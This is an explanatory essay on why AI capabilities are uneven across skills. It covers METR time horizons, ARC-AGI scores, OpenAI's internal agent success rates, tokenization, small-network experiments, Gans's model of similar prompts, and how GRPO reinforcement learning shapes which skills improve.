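Sense (c), that strong skills are improving faster than weak ones, is easier to test because it requires no human scores. In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for changes in the pace of progress on four measures: its own capabilities index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index of the unusual machine-learning tasks in WeirdML V2. The mathematics index comes from an item response model of individual questions, which puts school contests and research problems on one scale.

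Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each record, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a definite date. A flexible enough curve can match any past data, so the researchers judged each one by its predictions. They fitted it to the early results, checked its forecast for the next six months, added one more result and repeated the process.

On the first three records, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, so progress there had not sped up.

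Several other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the speed-up is better established than its size. The WeirdML result is weaker because its record includes only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. WeirdML also tests code that a program can grade, so it can't represent skills that are hard to check. Epoch AI suggests that progress on it may have stayed steady because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

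The three records that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked. That fits the idea that models are improving fastest where they were already strong, but the study doesn't test hard-to-grade skills such as editing, advice and judgement, so it can't show whether those sped up too. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, because reasoning models also began using much more computing power to answer each question.

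### Equal horizons and unequal doubling times

METR's time horizons allow a more direct comparison between kinds of work, because they express every skill in the same unit, human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

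chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is another item response model, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The average β on METR's software tasks is about 0.6. At that value, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 77% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 23% chance of completing a four-hour one.

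In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to other kinds of work, mostly using published benchmark scores. On science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons ranging from about 50 minutes to 200 or more, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by clicking and typing were 40 to 100 times shorter but were doubling about as fast. METR measured Tesla's self-driving software by a different method and found that its performance was doubling only about every 20 months.

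Seemingly small differences in doubling time soon produce large gaps. Suppose two skills start with the same horizon, but one horizon doubles every 4 months and the other every 20. After 20 months, the first horizon has doubled five times and is 32 times its original length, while the second has doubled once. The first is therefore 16 times as long as the second. The gap has widened in sense (c), and also in sense (a) if the scale is the logarithm of human time.

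Whether the gap between programming and computer use has widened depends on whether minutes or doublings are the better unit. If programming has a time horizon of 100 minutes and computer use one of 2 minutes, and both double every 4 months, a year later they will be 800 and 16 minutes. The difference in minutes will have grown eightfold, but the ratio will still be 50 to 1. Computer use will also still be a little under two years behind, because multiplying a horizon by 50 takes between five and six doublings.

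Doublings have a weakness too, because some take more improvement than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, allowing difficulty to rise unevenly with the time people need. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of computer use, which Fithian did not test, its short horizons in 2025 were in the easier range, so it could keep pace with programming in doublings while improving less.

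The time a task takes a human doesn't always measure its difficulty. METR found that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under 2 minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but this would be a poor measure of its skill, because a question about a long film may concern a single scene. METR left such benchmarks out of its main results. Including them would have added a very long horizon to the model's profile and made its skills look much more uneven than they are.

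The choice of domains is another limitation. METR notes that it had hardly any domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether weak skills generally catch up or stagnate. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. Some of the weakness in computer use may have come from poor tools, since the designers of one computer-use benchmark traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

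Horizons also don't show unevenness within a domain. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's software tasks. METR reports that over repeated runs of tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had failed only by chance, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Something other than length made GPT-5 succeed consistently at some of these tasks and fail consistently at others.

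METR's latest measurements, published on 20 November 2026, include longer tasks and some that depend more on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) gathered them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* to assess whether AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

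Models did much worse on judgement tasks. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and none met the standard. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who believes in sense (c) would expect a gap this large between checkable and open-ended work. But the newest models' results alone can't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, because that depends on how earlier models would have done on the same judgement tasks.

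### Uneven results within one job

Differences between skills also appear within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, are changing its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates that, from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded without human help about 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing the code that runs a finished model and serves it to users.

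The 54-point gap is striking because both jobs are in the same field and done by the same researchers. But it may reflect task length rather than skill, since success falls as tasks get longer and checking on a training run may be a shorter task than writing serving code. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the lower figure as agents failing 75% of the time, which overstates the failures. OpenAI counted success without human intervention, so the remaining 75% can include work that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in.

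The two figures come from a single period, so they show how large this gap is in sense (a) but not whether it is growing. The comparison with March uses task length, measured as the time OpenAI estimates a person would need.

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The gap between the two bands barely changed in percentage points, from 10 to 11. In log-odds it shrank from 0.69 to 0.46, because the longer tasks started from a lower base.

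OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate a change in the agents. The success rate would rise without any new skill if researchers learned what agents are bad at and stopped delegating it, and it would fall if they came to trust agents and gave them harder work. To measure the change in the agents alone, OpenAI would have to give the March and October agents the same sample of tasks.

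These rates are far below what benchmark horizons suggest. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of the two October bands gives a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, compared with a working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. In a similar comparison at an 80% success rate, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Naam argues that the difference is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

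That would be an important widening of the gap between tidy tasks and ordinary work. But the benchmark side of Naam's comparison is a projection from Epoch's index, so the growing difference may partly reflect an error in the projection. The tasks also differ. METR's come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while a real request may be vague, depend on earlier conversations or be impossible. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when it was checked automatically.

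### Tests that models used to fail

The record looks quite different for tests on which ordinary people did well but models once did badly. Of these tests, the ARC-AGI series has the longest record.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 75% (Gemini 3 Pro) | Online workers averaged 64% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 10–18% (GPT-5) | 53% (GPT-5.2) | Typical tester at 53% or lower; other averages run up to 75% |
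| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (all frontier systems, March 2026) | 63% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Won 42% of attempts at the public games |

On the first two versions, successive models of one family rose from well below the typical person to about the same level or higher. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have kept rising since, passing 90% in this December's competition. The third row is a looser comparison because it mixes companies, and because Astra's score takes into account how many moves it needed, while the human figure counts only wins.

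On these puzzles, the gap between AI and people closed, and in some cases models overtook people. This is narrowing in sense (b). It is also evidence against the broadest form of sense (c), because rule-finding was one of the models' weakest skills and improved very quickly.

The main reason for doubt is that scores dropped each time a new version of ARC-AGI appeared. GPT-5.2 had reached 53% on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2025, but every frontier system scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 was launched three months later. If the earlier gains had come from a broad improvement in working out unfamiliar rules, more of them should have carried over to ARC-AGI-3's games. Some of the drop is due to the new format, in which a model has to explore without instructions, and to scoring that penalises wasted moves. The harness also affects scores, as Astra's 99.9% with its reasoning preserved shows. Still, the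 sequence suggests that models were improving on one kind of puzzle at a time.

These tests were also bound to show improvement, because their designers picked tasks that models failed. A fairer comparison would track results on a sample of easy tasks chosen without regard to whether models failed them, including some that older models could already do.

### Which gaps are growing

The claim that strong skills are improving faster than weak ones is well supported for some pairs of skills and fails for others. Software horizons have been doubling about five times as fast as Tesla's self-driving performance, and progress in mathematics and code sped up when reasoning models arrived. But computer use kept pace with programming when progress is counted in doublings, and models went from notoriously weak on the ARC puzzles to better than most people. The open-ended judgement that METR tested could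 belong to either group, and it is the most important case to settle because people most often predict that models will lag there.

The overall spread of scores, sense (a), shows no consistent direction. Scores on Google's 17 benchmarks moved closer together between two Gemini generations, while GPT-5's scores across ten cognitive domains were somewhat further apart than GPT-4's. OpenAI's figures by task length show either no change or a narrowing, depending on the scale. These results do not support a claim that the spread is growing or shrinking unless the claim specifies the skills and the scale.

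Models remain clearly unlike people in sense (b) because they lead every human group in scientific knowledge but perform at a much more ordinary level on puzzles and long practical tasks. Some of their best-known weaknesses relative to people have shrunk. It is still unclear whether the whole profile is becoming more human, because nobody has measured in the same way how fast their lead in science is growing, and the four-axis model fills many of its gaps with the assumption that new releases are better.

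Studies have measured inconsistency on near-identical tasks, sense (d), but have not established a trend. GPT-5's reliable successes and reliable failures on tasks of similar length date from 2025, and the results for question families in *Humanity's First Exam* date from November 2026. The two tests are too different to compare, so these studies can't show whether the inconsistency that frustrates users most is getting better or worse.

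## Unevenness that is there before reinforcement learning

Some of the unevenness that people blame on reinforcement learning was there before it. GPT-3 was already unreliable at simple arithmetic in 2020, and GPT-4's scores varied widely across the ten cognitive domains well before RLVR was in wide use. Measuring how much reinforcement learning contributed to a gap requires subtracting the part that was already there, ideally by testing the base model.

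### Letters, pictures and memory

Language models receive text as numbered pieces called tokens, not as letters. Before training starts, developers build a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into these tokens. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from very small units, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as single tokens and rarer ones as several. OpenAI reports that the tokenizer for its gpt-oss models has 201,088 tokens.

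Suppose a tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". The model receives three numbers that don't show how many r's each piece contains (zero, one and two). It can only have learned these counts from other text, such as spelling lists. Counting the r's is therefore trivial for people, who can see the letters, but requires obscure knowledge from the model.

Questions about the letters in "strawberry" were for a while the usual example of jaggedness. In Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), the transcript of an April interview, Karpathy says he thinks developers have since patched the problem. A model can get around the problem by writing the word with spaces between the letters, so that each letter becomes its own token, and then counting them. Tokens therefore make letter counting harder to learn but not impossible, and later training can narrow the gap.

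In Karpathy's newer example, he wants to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The best models that month answered that he should walk, a mistake that tokenisation can't explain because the question has nothing to do with spelling.

Pictures also have to become numbers before a model can use them. A common design divides the image into a grid of small squares, and part of the network turns each square into a list of numbers, which can lose fine detail. Most of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam* were to questions about images. August (2026), a screenwriter who spent several hours on informal tests in July, found frontier models "shockingly bad" at jigsaw puzzles.

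A model can fail a jigsaw puzzle because it has trouble seeing the image, planning, or keeping track of the pieces, and August did not establish which was the cause. The box-searching task that Haznitrama and colleagues gave to GPT-5 is better evidence of a visual problem, because adding a description in words made its score almost perfect. GPT-5 could evidently do the reasoning but had trouble getting the facts out of the image.

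Missing long-term memory has a simpler cause. A model's parameters usually stop changing when training ends, so whatever a user tells it stays in the input for that conversation and leaves no trace in the network. That is why GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories, although GPT-5 was trained with far more reinforcement learning. Training can teach a model to keep better notes in a file, but rewards during training cannot make its parameters change afterwards.

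### Chess and the choice of training text

Pretraining data covers some subjects more than others, partly because of what developers choose to include. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Karpathy gives the example of chess, which improved a great deal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He attributes the improvement to "a huge amount of chess data" that someone at OpenAI decided to add to the pretraining set, though he says he read this on the internet. Many people had assumed the improvement came from general progress.

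According to an appendix of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper, GPT-4's pretraining data included move-by-move records of chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher, roughly the level of a strong club player. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, thought this explained why no other company's models had yet shown any talent for chess.

The appendix confirms that the games were in GPT-4's training data and that OpenAI selected them for quality. It does not give the number of games or compare them with GPT-3.5's data, and GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. To show that the games caused the improvement, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the games and one without. The explanation is still plausible, and it matters for comparing model generations because an evaluator who tested chess would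 have recorded a sudden spike that had nothing to do with RLVR.

Firmer evidence shows that data can change scores a lot. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of published model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Over the whole period, better data made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computing power, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. A change of pretraining data is therefore a serious rival explanation whenever a new model's profile looks different, although these figures are averages over ten fairly easy benchmarks and don't show which skills gained most.

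### A puzzle solver that cannot finish a solved puzzle

The training text of frontier models is secret and far too large to inspect. Bhatia's sliding-tile experiment avoids this problem because he made all the data himself. The puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and one empty square in a four-by-four grid. A conventional algorithm solved a million random boards, and each solution was written as a line of symbols, with 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop at the end. Bhatia then trained a small GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next symbol in these lines, using no rewards at any stage.

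The model played exactly the algorithm's moves on 2,996 of 3,000 new random boards. It solved two of the remaining four by a different route and failed to solve the other two. It could not have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible arrangements.

Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move from being solved. It made a few moves and lost by trying to move a tile that was stuck. It did the same with a board that was already solved, where the right response was a full stop. It was confident in its initial wrong moves, assigning them a probability of more than 97%.

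This is because Bhatia drew the boards at random. Most random boards need at least 30 moves, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. A million random boards would probably include none that close, so the model had probably never started from an easy position.

The model had, however, encountered easy positions constantly, because every solution in the training data ends with a move from a board that is one step from completion. In testing, it played that last move correctly thousands of times, but it failed when the same position came at the start of the line instead of the end. It had learned to handle positions where they usually occur in the text, which is narrower than knowing how to solve the puzzle.

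Imitation alone can therefore produce a baffling kind of jaggedness, in which a model succeeds on hard cases and fails on easy ones. This result doesn't show how often that happens in frontier models, because their training text is far more varied than a million shuffled boards. The car wash question may be a similar case, since people seldom write down that you need to bring the car.

### Learning one task and half-learning another

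Bhatia's model failed on inputs that were missing from its data. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) considers a different cause, that a network learns only as much of an underlying skill as its main task requires.

The experiment uses an artificial game with two tasks, A and B. In each round the network receives a board made up of four records, each of which puts a weight into one of five slots. Task A is to add up the weights in each slot. Task B is to predict what type of board comes next, and it works like this:

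1. The total in slot 1 makes the current board low (12 or less), neutral (13 to 23) or high (24 or more). The other four slots are irrelevant.
2. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone.
3. If the switch is off, the next board is low, neutral or high with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If it is on, the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

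B therefore depends on part of A and on a memory of earlier boards. Tsiokos trained small networks of about 40,000 parameters on B alone, running each version of the experiment three times.

Tsiokos used probes to measure how much of A the networks had learned. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a slot's total from the internal numbers of a network that has finished training. Tsiokos trained each probe on 2,048 boards and tested it on 512 others.

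| | Before training | After training on B |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1, which B needs | 26–37% | 97–98% |
| Slots 2 to 5, which B does not need | 24–37% | 5–10% |

The untrained networks score above zero because even random parameters preserve some information about the input. Training made slot 1 almost perfectly readable and the other slots less readable than before. Part of that decline comes from how the probe weights rare totals. A more flexible probe still scored about 38% on the unneeded slots, down from about 60%, so some of the information remained but was harder to extract. In a separate version of the game where B could depend on any slot, probes read all five with 88–95% accuracy.

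B itself was uneven, which is more surprising than a network neglecting slots it has no use for. On ordinary sequences the networks' predictions were almost perfect, with an average error of at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that knows the current board but ignores the earlier ones. But on sequences that Tsiokos built to test specific situations, the worst predictions misplaced about 0.25 of the probability. That is the full difference between the switch being on and off, so in those cases a network did about as badly as if it had the switch in the wrong position.

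Many of the mistakes came from the part of A that the networks seemed to have mastered. Tsiokos tested a later set of networks, again trained only on B, on all 24,435 possible boards and counted the misreads, where a network treated a board as the wrong type. The three runs had 58, 328 and 87 misreads. About 92% of these were on boards with slot-1 totals within one unit of a cutoff, although such boards make up only about 4% of all boards. A probe can read a total correctly nearly every time while the network still confuses a 12 with a 13, a difference that matters for B.

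The uneven grasp of A is linked to just under half of B's failures in the sequences Tsiokos examined. Of the 162 selected sequences, 42 had errors above the tolerance. Twenty of those 42 coincided with a misread of the current board, three were associated with the memory of earlier boards, and 19 remained unexplained. The sequences were not a random sample, so the share may differ elsewhere.

Other comparisons changed a single factor and kept the training data the same.

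| Change | Misreads before, in three runs | Misreads after |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding the network's own slot totals into its prediction | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
| Giving each exact total its own input instead of writing it as a fraction | 317, 121, 10 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Training on exact probabilities instead of sampled outcomes | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |

The networks in the first row had also trained on A, and got every slot total right on roughly 80% of boards. But their predictions made little use of those totals until Tsiokos connected the totals to the predictions. The second row resembles the token problem on a small scale, since both versions contain the same information in different forms. Better target probabilities helped two runs and harmed the third. Even networks that received exact totals in the easier form sometimes failed at least one test of B.

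Tsiokos also took networks that computed the totals perfectly and trained them further on B alone. After a single update, they were right on only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 short test sequences. With a step size one tenth as large, they were right on 1,554, 1,468 and 1,553, and when Tsiokos blocked B's influence on that part of the network, nothing was lost. So further training on one target can damage a neighbouring skill even without rewards. If a model gets worse at something after reinforcement learning, the cause may be further training on a narrow target rather than anything specific to reinforcement.

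These results all come from one game and very small networks. Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems also only partly learn the skills that underlie their main task.

### Gans's model of similar prompts

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a mathematical account of sense (d), in which a model answers one prompt correctly and a very similar one wrongly. It places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, and the answers follow a Brownian path, the continuous version of a random walk. The difference between the answers at two points is normally distributed around zero, with a variance equal to the distance between the points. Neighbouring tasks usually have similar answers, but the path is rough, so even a short step can change the answer noticeably.

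The AI has the correct answers at random points along the line. Elsewhere it uses the best possible estimate, which is a straight line between the nearest correct answers on either side.

To find the error of that guess, take two known points a distance X apart and a task at distance d from the left one. Let t = d/X be the fraction of the way across. Call the change in the true answer from the left point to the task U, and the change from the task to the right point V. They are independent, with variances d and X − d. Subtracting the straight-line guess from the true answer leaves

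error = (1 − t)U − tV

The variance of the error, which is also its average squared size, is then

σ² = (1 − t)²d + t²(X − d) = d(X − d)/X

The error is zero at either known point and largest in the middle, where σ² is X/4. The average σ² over the gap is X/6. In a gap of 8, σ² is about 0.88 for a task at distance 1 from a known point and 2 for a task in the middle. In a gap of 2, σ² is 0.5 in the middle.

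Gans uses those two lengths to show why averages mislead. If gaps of 2 and 8 alternate along the line, the average gap is 5. But the long gaps cover 80% of the line, so a task placed at random on it falls in a gap of average length 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The average error in a gap is its length divided by 6, so a benchmark with equally many questions from each gap would give an average error of 0.83, while a user whose tasks fall evenly along the line would experience 1.13. If the known points are completely random, the user's average error is exactly twice the benchmark's, 1/(3λ) instead of 1/(6λ), where λ is the number of known points per unit of length.

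The average also doesn't show which tasks are safe to give the AI. Suppose a user can tolerate a σ² of up to 1. The AI looks good enough on the benchmark's figure of 0.83, but the true average is 1.13, so a user who knows this and can't tell tasks apart should reject it. However, σ² is within tolerance everywhere in the short gaps and within about 1.17 of either end of the long ones, which together make up 43% of all tasks. A user who knew where the known points were could benefit from giving the AI those tasks and keeping the rest.

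That knowledge is hard to get in practice. Bhatia's model assigned more than 97% confidence to its blunders, so a model's own confidence can be a poor guide to how unfamiliar a task is.

The theory depends heavily on its assumptions. Real tasks don't lie along a line, and Gans chose the Brownian path because it makes the algebra easy. Nobody has measured the gaps in a real model. Benchmarks need not favour well-covered areas, since *Humanity's First Exam* deliberately targets poorly covered ones. Tsiokos also objects that gaps in coverage can't be the only cause of unevenness, because some of the changes to the small networks cut misreads up to 17-fold even though the training data stayed the same.

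Within the theory, a larger model is one with more known points. Doubling them everywhere halves every gap and every error, but the user still spends 80% of the time in the longer gaps, and those still have four times the error of the shorter ones. Jaggedness shrinks in absolute terms and stays the same in relative terms. The outcome is different if a developer adds knowledge selectively. Here is what happens to the 2-and-8 pattern when new points go in the middle of existing gaps:

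| New known points | Resulting gaps | Benchmark's average error | User's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 8 | 0.83 | 1.13 |
| One in each gap | 1, 1, 4, 4 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| One in the long gap | 2, 4, 4 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| One in the short gap | 1, 1, 8 | 0.56 | 1.10 |

A one-point improvement in either the long gap or the short gap improves the benchmark by a third. But the point in the long gap nearly halves the error for the user, while the point in the short gap reduces it by 3%. A developer who keeps improving what a model already does well can therefore report steady progress while users notice hardly any.

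## How reinforcement learning can shift the profile

RLVR directly trains a model only on tasks that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. This follows from the arithmetic of a single training step and is the main reason to expect RLVR to improve skills unevenly. Skills outside the training tasks may improve or get worse, but only as a side effect.

### One training step

Many developers of open models use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). When a program does the marking, one step works like this:

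1. The model writes several answers to each question in a batch. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question, but eight is enough to show the idea.
2. The program gives each answer a reward, r, of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the others for the same question. The result is the answer's advantage, A = (r − m) / s, where m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation.
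4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens in answers with a negative advantage become less likely.

If three of the eight answers are correct, m is 0.375 and s is 0.484. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.29, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.77.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct solution includes unnecessary steps, training reinforces those steps too. If a solution goes wrong only in its last line, training also discourages the good work before it. These errors tend to average out over many attempts, because useful steps appear more often in correct answers than in incorrect ones.

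GRPO also limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, usually to a relative increase of about 20%. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that this favours tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can reach 100%. Raising the limit to 28% kept the model's answers more varied.

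### Where the signal vanishes

If all eight answers to a question get the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. When each answer succeeds independently with probability p, this happens with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. A developer can keep sampling until there is at least one success and one failure, which takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 answers on average, according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

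| Success rate | Groups of eight with identical results | Average attempts until results differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 100 |
| 10% | 43% | 10 |
| 50% | Under 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 43% | 10 |
| 99% | 92% | 100 |

Training is most efficient on questions the model gets right about half the time. The DAPO team found that more questions became useless as training went on, because the model always got them right. They began discarding questions the model always got right or always got wrong, and sampled others to fill the batch. Added to their other changes, this raised the score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 42% to 50%.

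Dividing by s partly makes up for rare successes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this division enlarges the advantages in groups where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A single success in eight has an advantage of +2.65, about twice that of each success when three succeed. A skill with a 1% success rate therefore gets a strong training signal occasionally, but 92% of its groups contain no successes and give no signal.

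To receive much training pressure, a skill needs a supply of tasks, some initial success, and the automatic checker that Karpathy emphasises. Proof-checking software may be able to check a proof of a very hard theorem, but a model that never finds a proof gets no signal from trying. Good advice has no simple checker, so it needs another kind of reward. Counting mugs in a photo can be checked automatically once someone labels the photos, so if a model gets little practice at it, the reason is not a limitation of reinforcement learning.

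The same arithmetic helps explain why absurd mistakes can survive a lot of training. If a model answered each easy question correctly 97% of the time, roughly the average for the best models on *Humanity's First Exam*, all eight answers would be correct in 78% of groups. Most of the computing power spent on those questions would be wasted, so a developer has more to gain from harder ones.

Reinforcement learning can, however, make a profile more even among the skills a developer trains. If the mix of tasks stays fixed, a skill the model has mastered stops producing updates, so more of the remaining updates come from skills it is still learning. The strong skill pulls further ahead only if the developer keeps adding harder tasks for it. The gap between trained and untrained skills is more likely to widen.

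### How little a long attempt reveals

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated how many bits of information a model can learn from each attempt. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, the model gets some information from every token. Identifying one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most the model could learn from it. Later in training, the model can mostly guess the next token, so the figure falls to about 3 bits by Ord's estimate.

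A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. Ord considered 10,000 tokens a reasonable length for a reasoning problem around the time of OpenAI's o1, which gives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, he guessed a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. An attempt provides a full bit only when the success rate is 50%. At 1% or 99%, the result is so predictable that it provides only about 0.08 bits.

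The difference matters most for skills that a model can practise only on long tasks. A billion generated tokens is enough for 12,500 groups of eight attempts at 10,000 tokens per attempt, but only 125 groups at a million tokens per attempt.

Long tasks also tend to have low success rates. *h1* (2025) analyses a simple case in which a model earns the reward only if every step is right. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds 60% of the time and a hundred-step task 0.6% of the time. For the hundred-step task, about 95% of groups of eight attempts would have no success at all. Practice on shorter tasks can make the individual steps more reliable, but *h1* assumes that this practice can't improve any part of the skill specific to longer tasks, such as keeping track of earlier results. How much of a real task fits that assumption is an open question.

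Ord hypothesizes that RLVR will deepen the skills that developers target and do less for the rest, because it supplies so little information. Pretraining, by contrast, covered thousands of subjects that nobody had singled out, so a better score on one usually came with gains on many others. As a precedent, he cites DeepMind's work on Atari games, where training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

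Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, not measurements of how much it does learn. Partial credit could raise the limits, and learning whether a program works may be more useful than learning the exact wording of an internet comment.

The blog essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning often produces large gains within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten, which would be very strange if the number of bits were what mattered. The essay explains this by arguing that nearly all the bits in pretraining concern irrelevant details of the text, whereas the single bit from a reward concerns exactly what the developer wants.

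This weakens the argument that RLVR must have small effects, but not the argument that its effects are narrow. The essay attributes uneven gains to an uneven objective, which gives a strong signal for a small set of tasks and none for the others. It also describes how developers first continue pretraining on text that resembles the target tasks, called mid-training, until the model succeeds often enough for rewards to work. A gain that appears to come from RLVR may therefore be due in good part to mid-training.

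### How training on one skill helps another

A model's skills share parameters, so training it on mathematics can change how it does nearly everything else. The most plausible benefits come from habits useful in many subjects, such as checking a result, going back after a mistake, reasoning for longer and keeping notes.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Its success rate rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. Its answers became twice as long, and it wrote "Wait", usually a sign that it was about to check something, 5.7 times per answer, up from 0.3.

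To find out which changes mattered, the researchers generated answers with the original model but substituted the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. Replacing only about 4% of tokens recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the original model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% on its own.

By contrast, forcing the model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its success rate to 4.5%. Checking helps only at the right moment, and a fixed rule can interrupt reasoning that was going well. This could limit transfer, because a model that has learned to stop and check when its algebra looks wrong may not recognise a wrong turn in a legal argument.

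Reinforcement learning may also improve a model's ability to recover from mistakes. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks in which they act, see the result and act again. They then started a trained model and its original from the same position, just after a mistake. In a programming task, the trained model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the original 22.9%. In a game of crossing a frozen lake without falling through the ice, the figures were 51.3% and 38.6%.

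Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) found in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that a model trained to answer questions with a search tool improved mainly at using what it found, rather than at choosing what to search for. The same training left its score on mathematics without the tool unchanged, even though using evidence well sounds like a general skill. More speculatively, reinforcement learning might teach a model to keep notes, which would help on any task too long to fit in its input, but only if the training tasks are long enough to reward note-keeping.

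### How it does harm

Forgetting is the most obvious risk. In one DeepSeekMath experiment, researchers trained a small model on code and then on mathematics. The mathematics training lowered its score on one programming test from 25.0% to 12.2% and on another from 40.0% to 17.0%, but raised its score on a broad knowledge test from 25.0% to 36.2%. Mixing the code and mathematics prevented most of the loss in programming.

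That experiment used next-token training, so rewards can't have caused the loss, or the damage in Tsiokos's small networks. The original GRPO penalizes a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, which should give some protection. The DAPO team removed the penalty, arguing that a model has to change a lot to learn long reasoning.

Training can also do harm by making a model's style more uniform. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem, the original model's answers had an average of 15.6 different openings, and the trained model's had 3.2. Uniformity does little damage in mathematics, where only the result counts, but it would be a problem in fiction or brainstorming.

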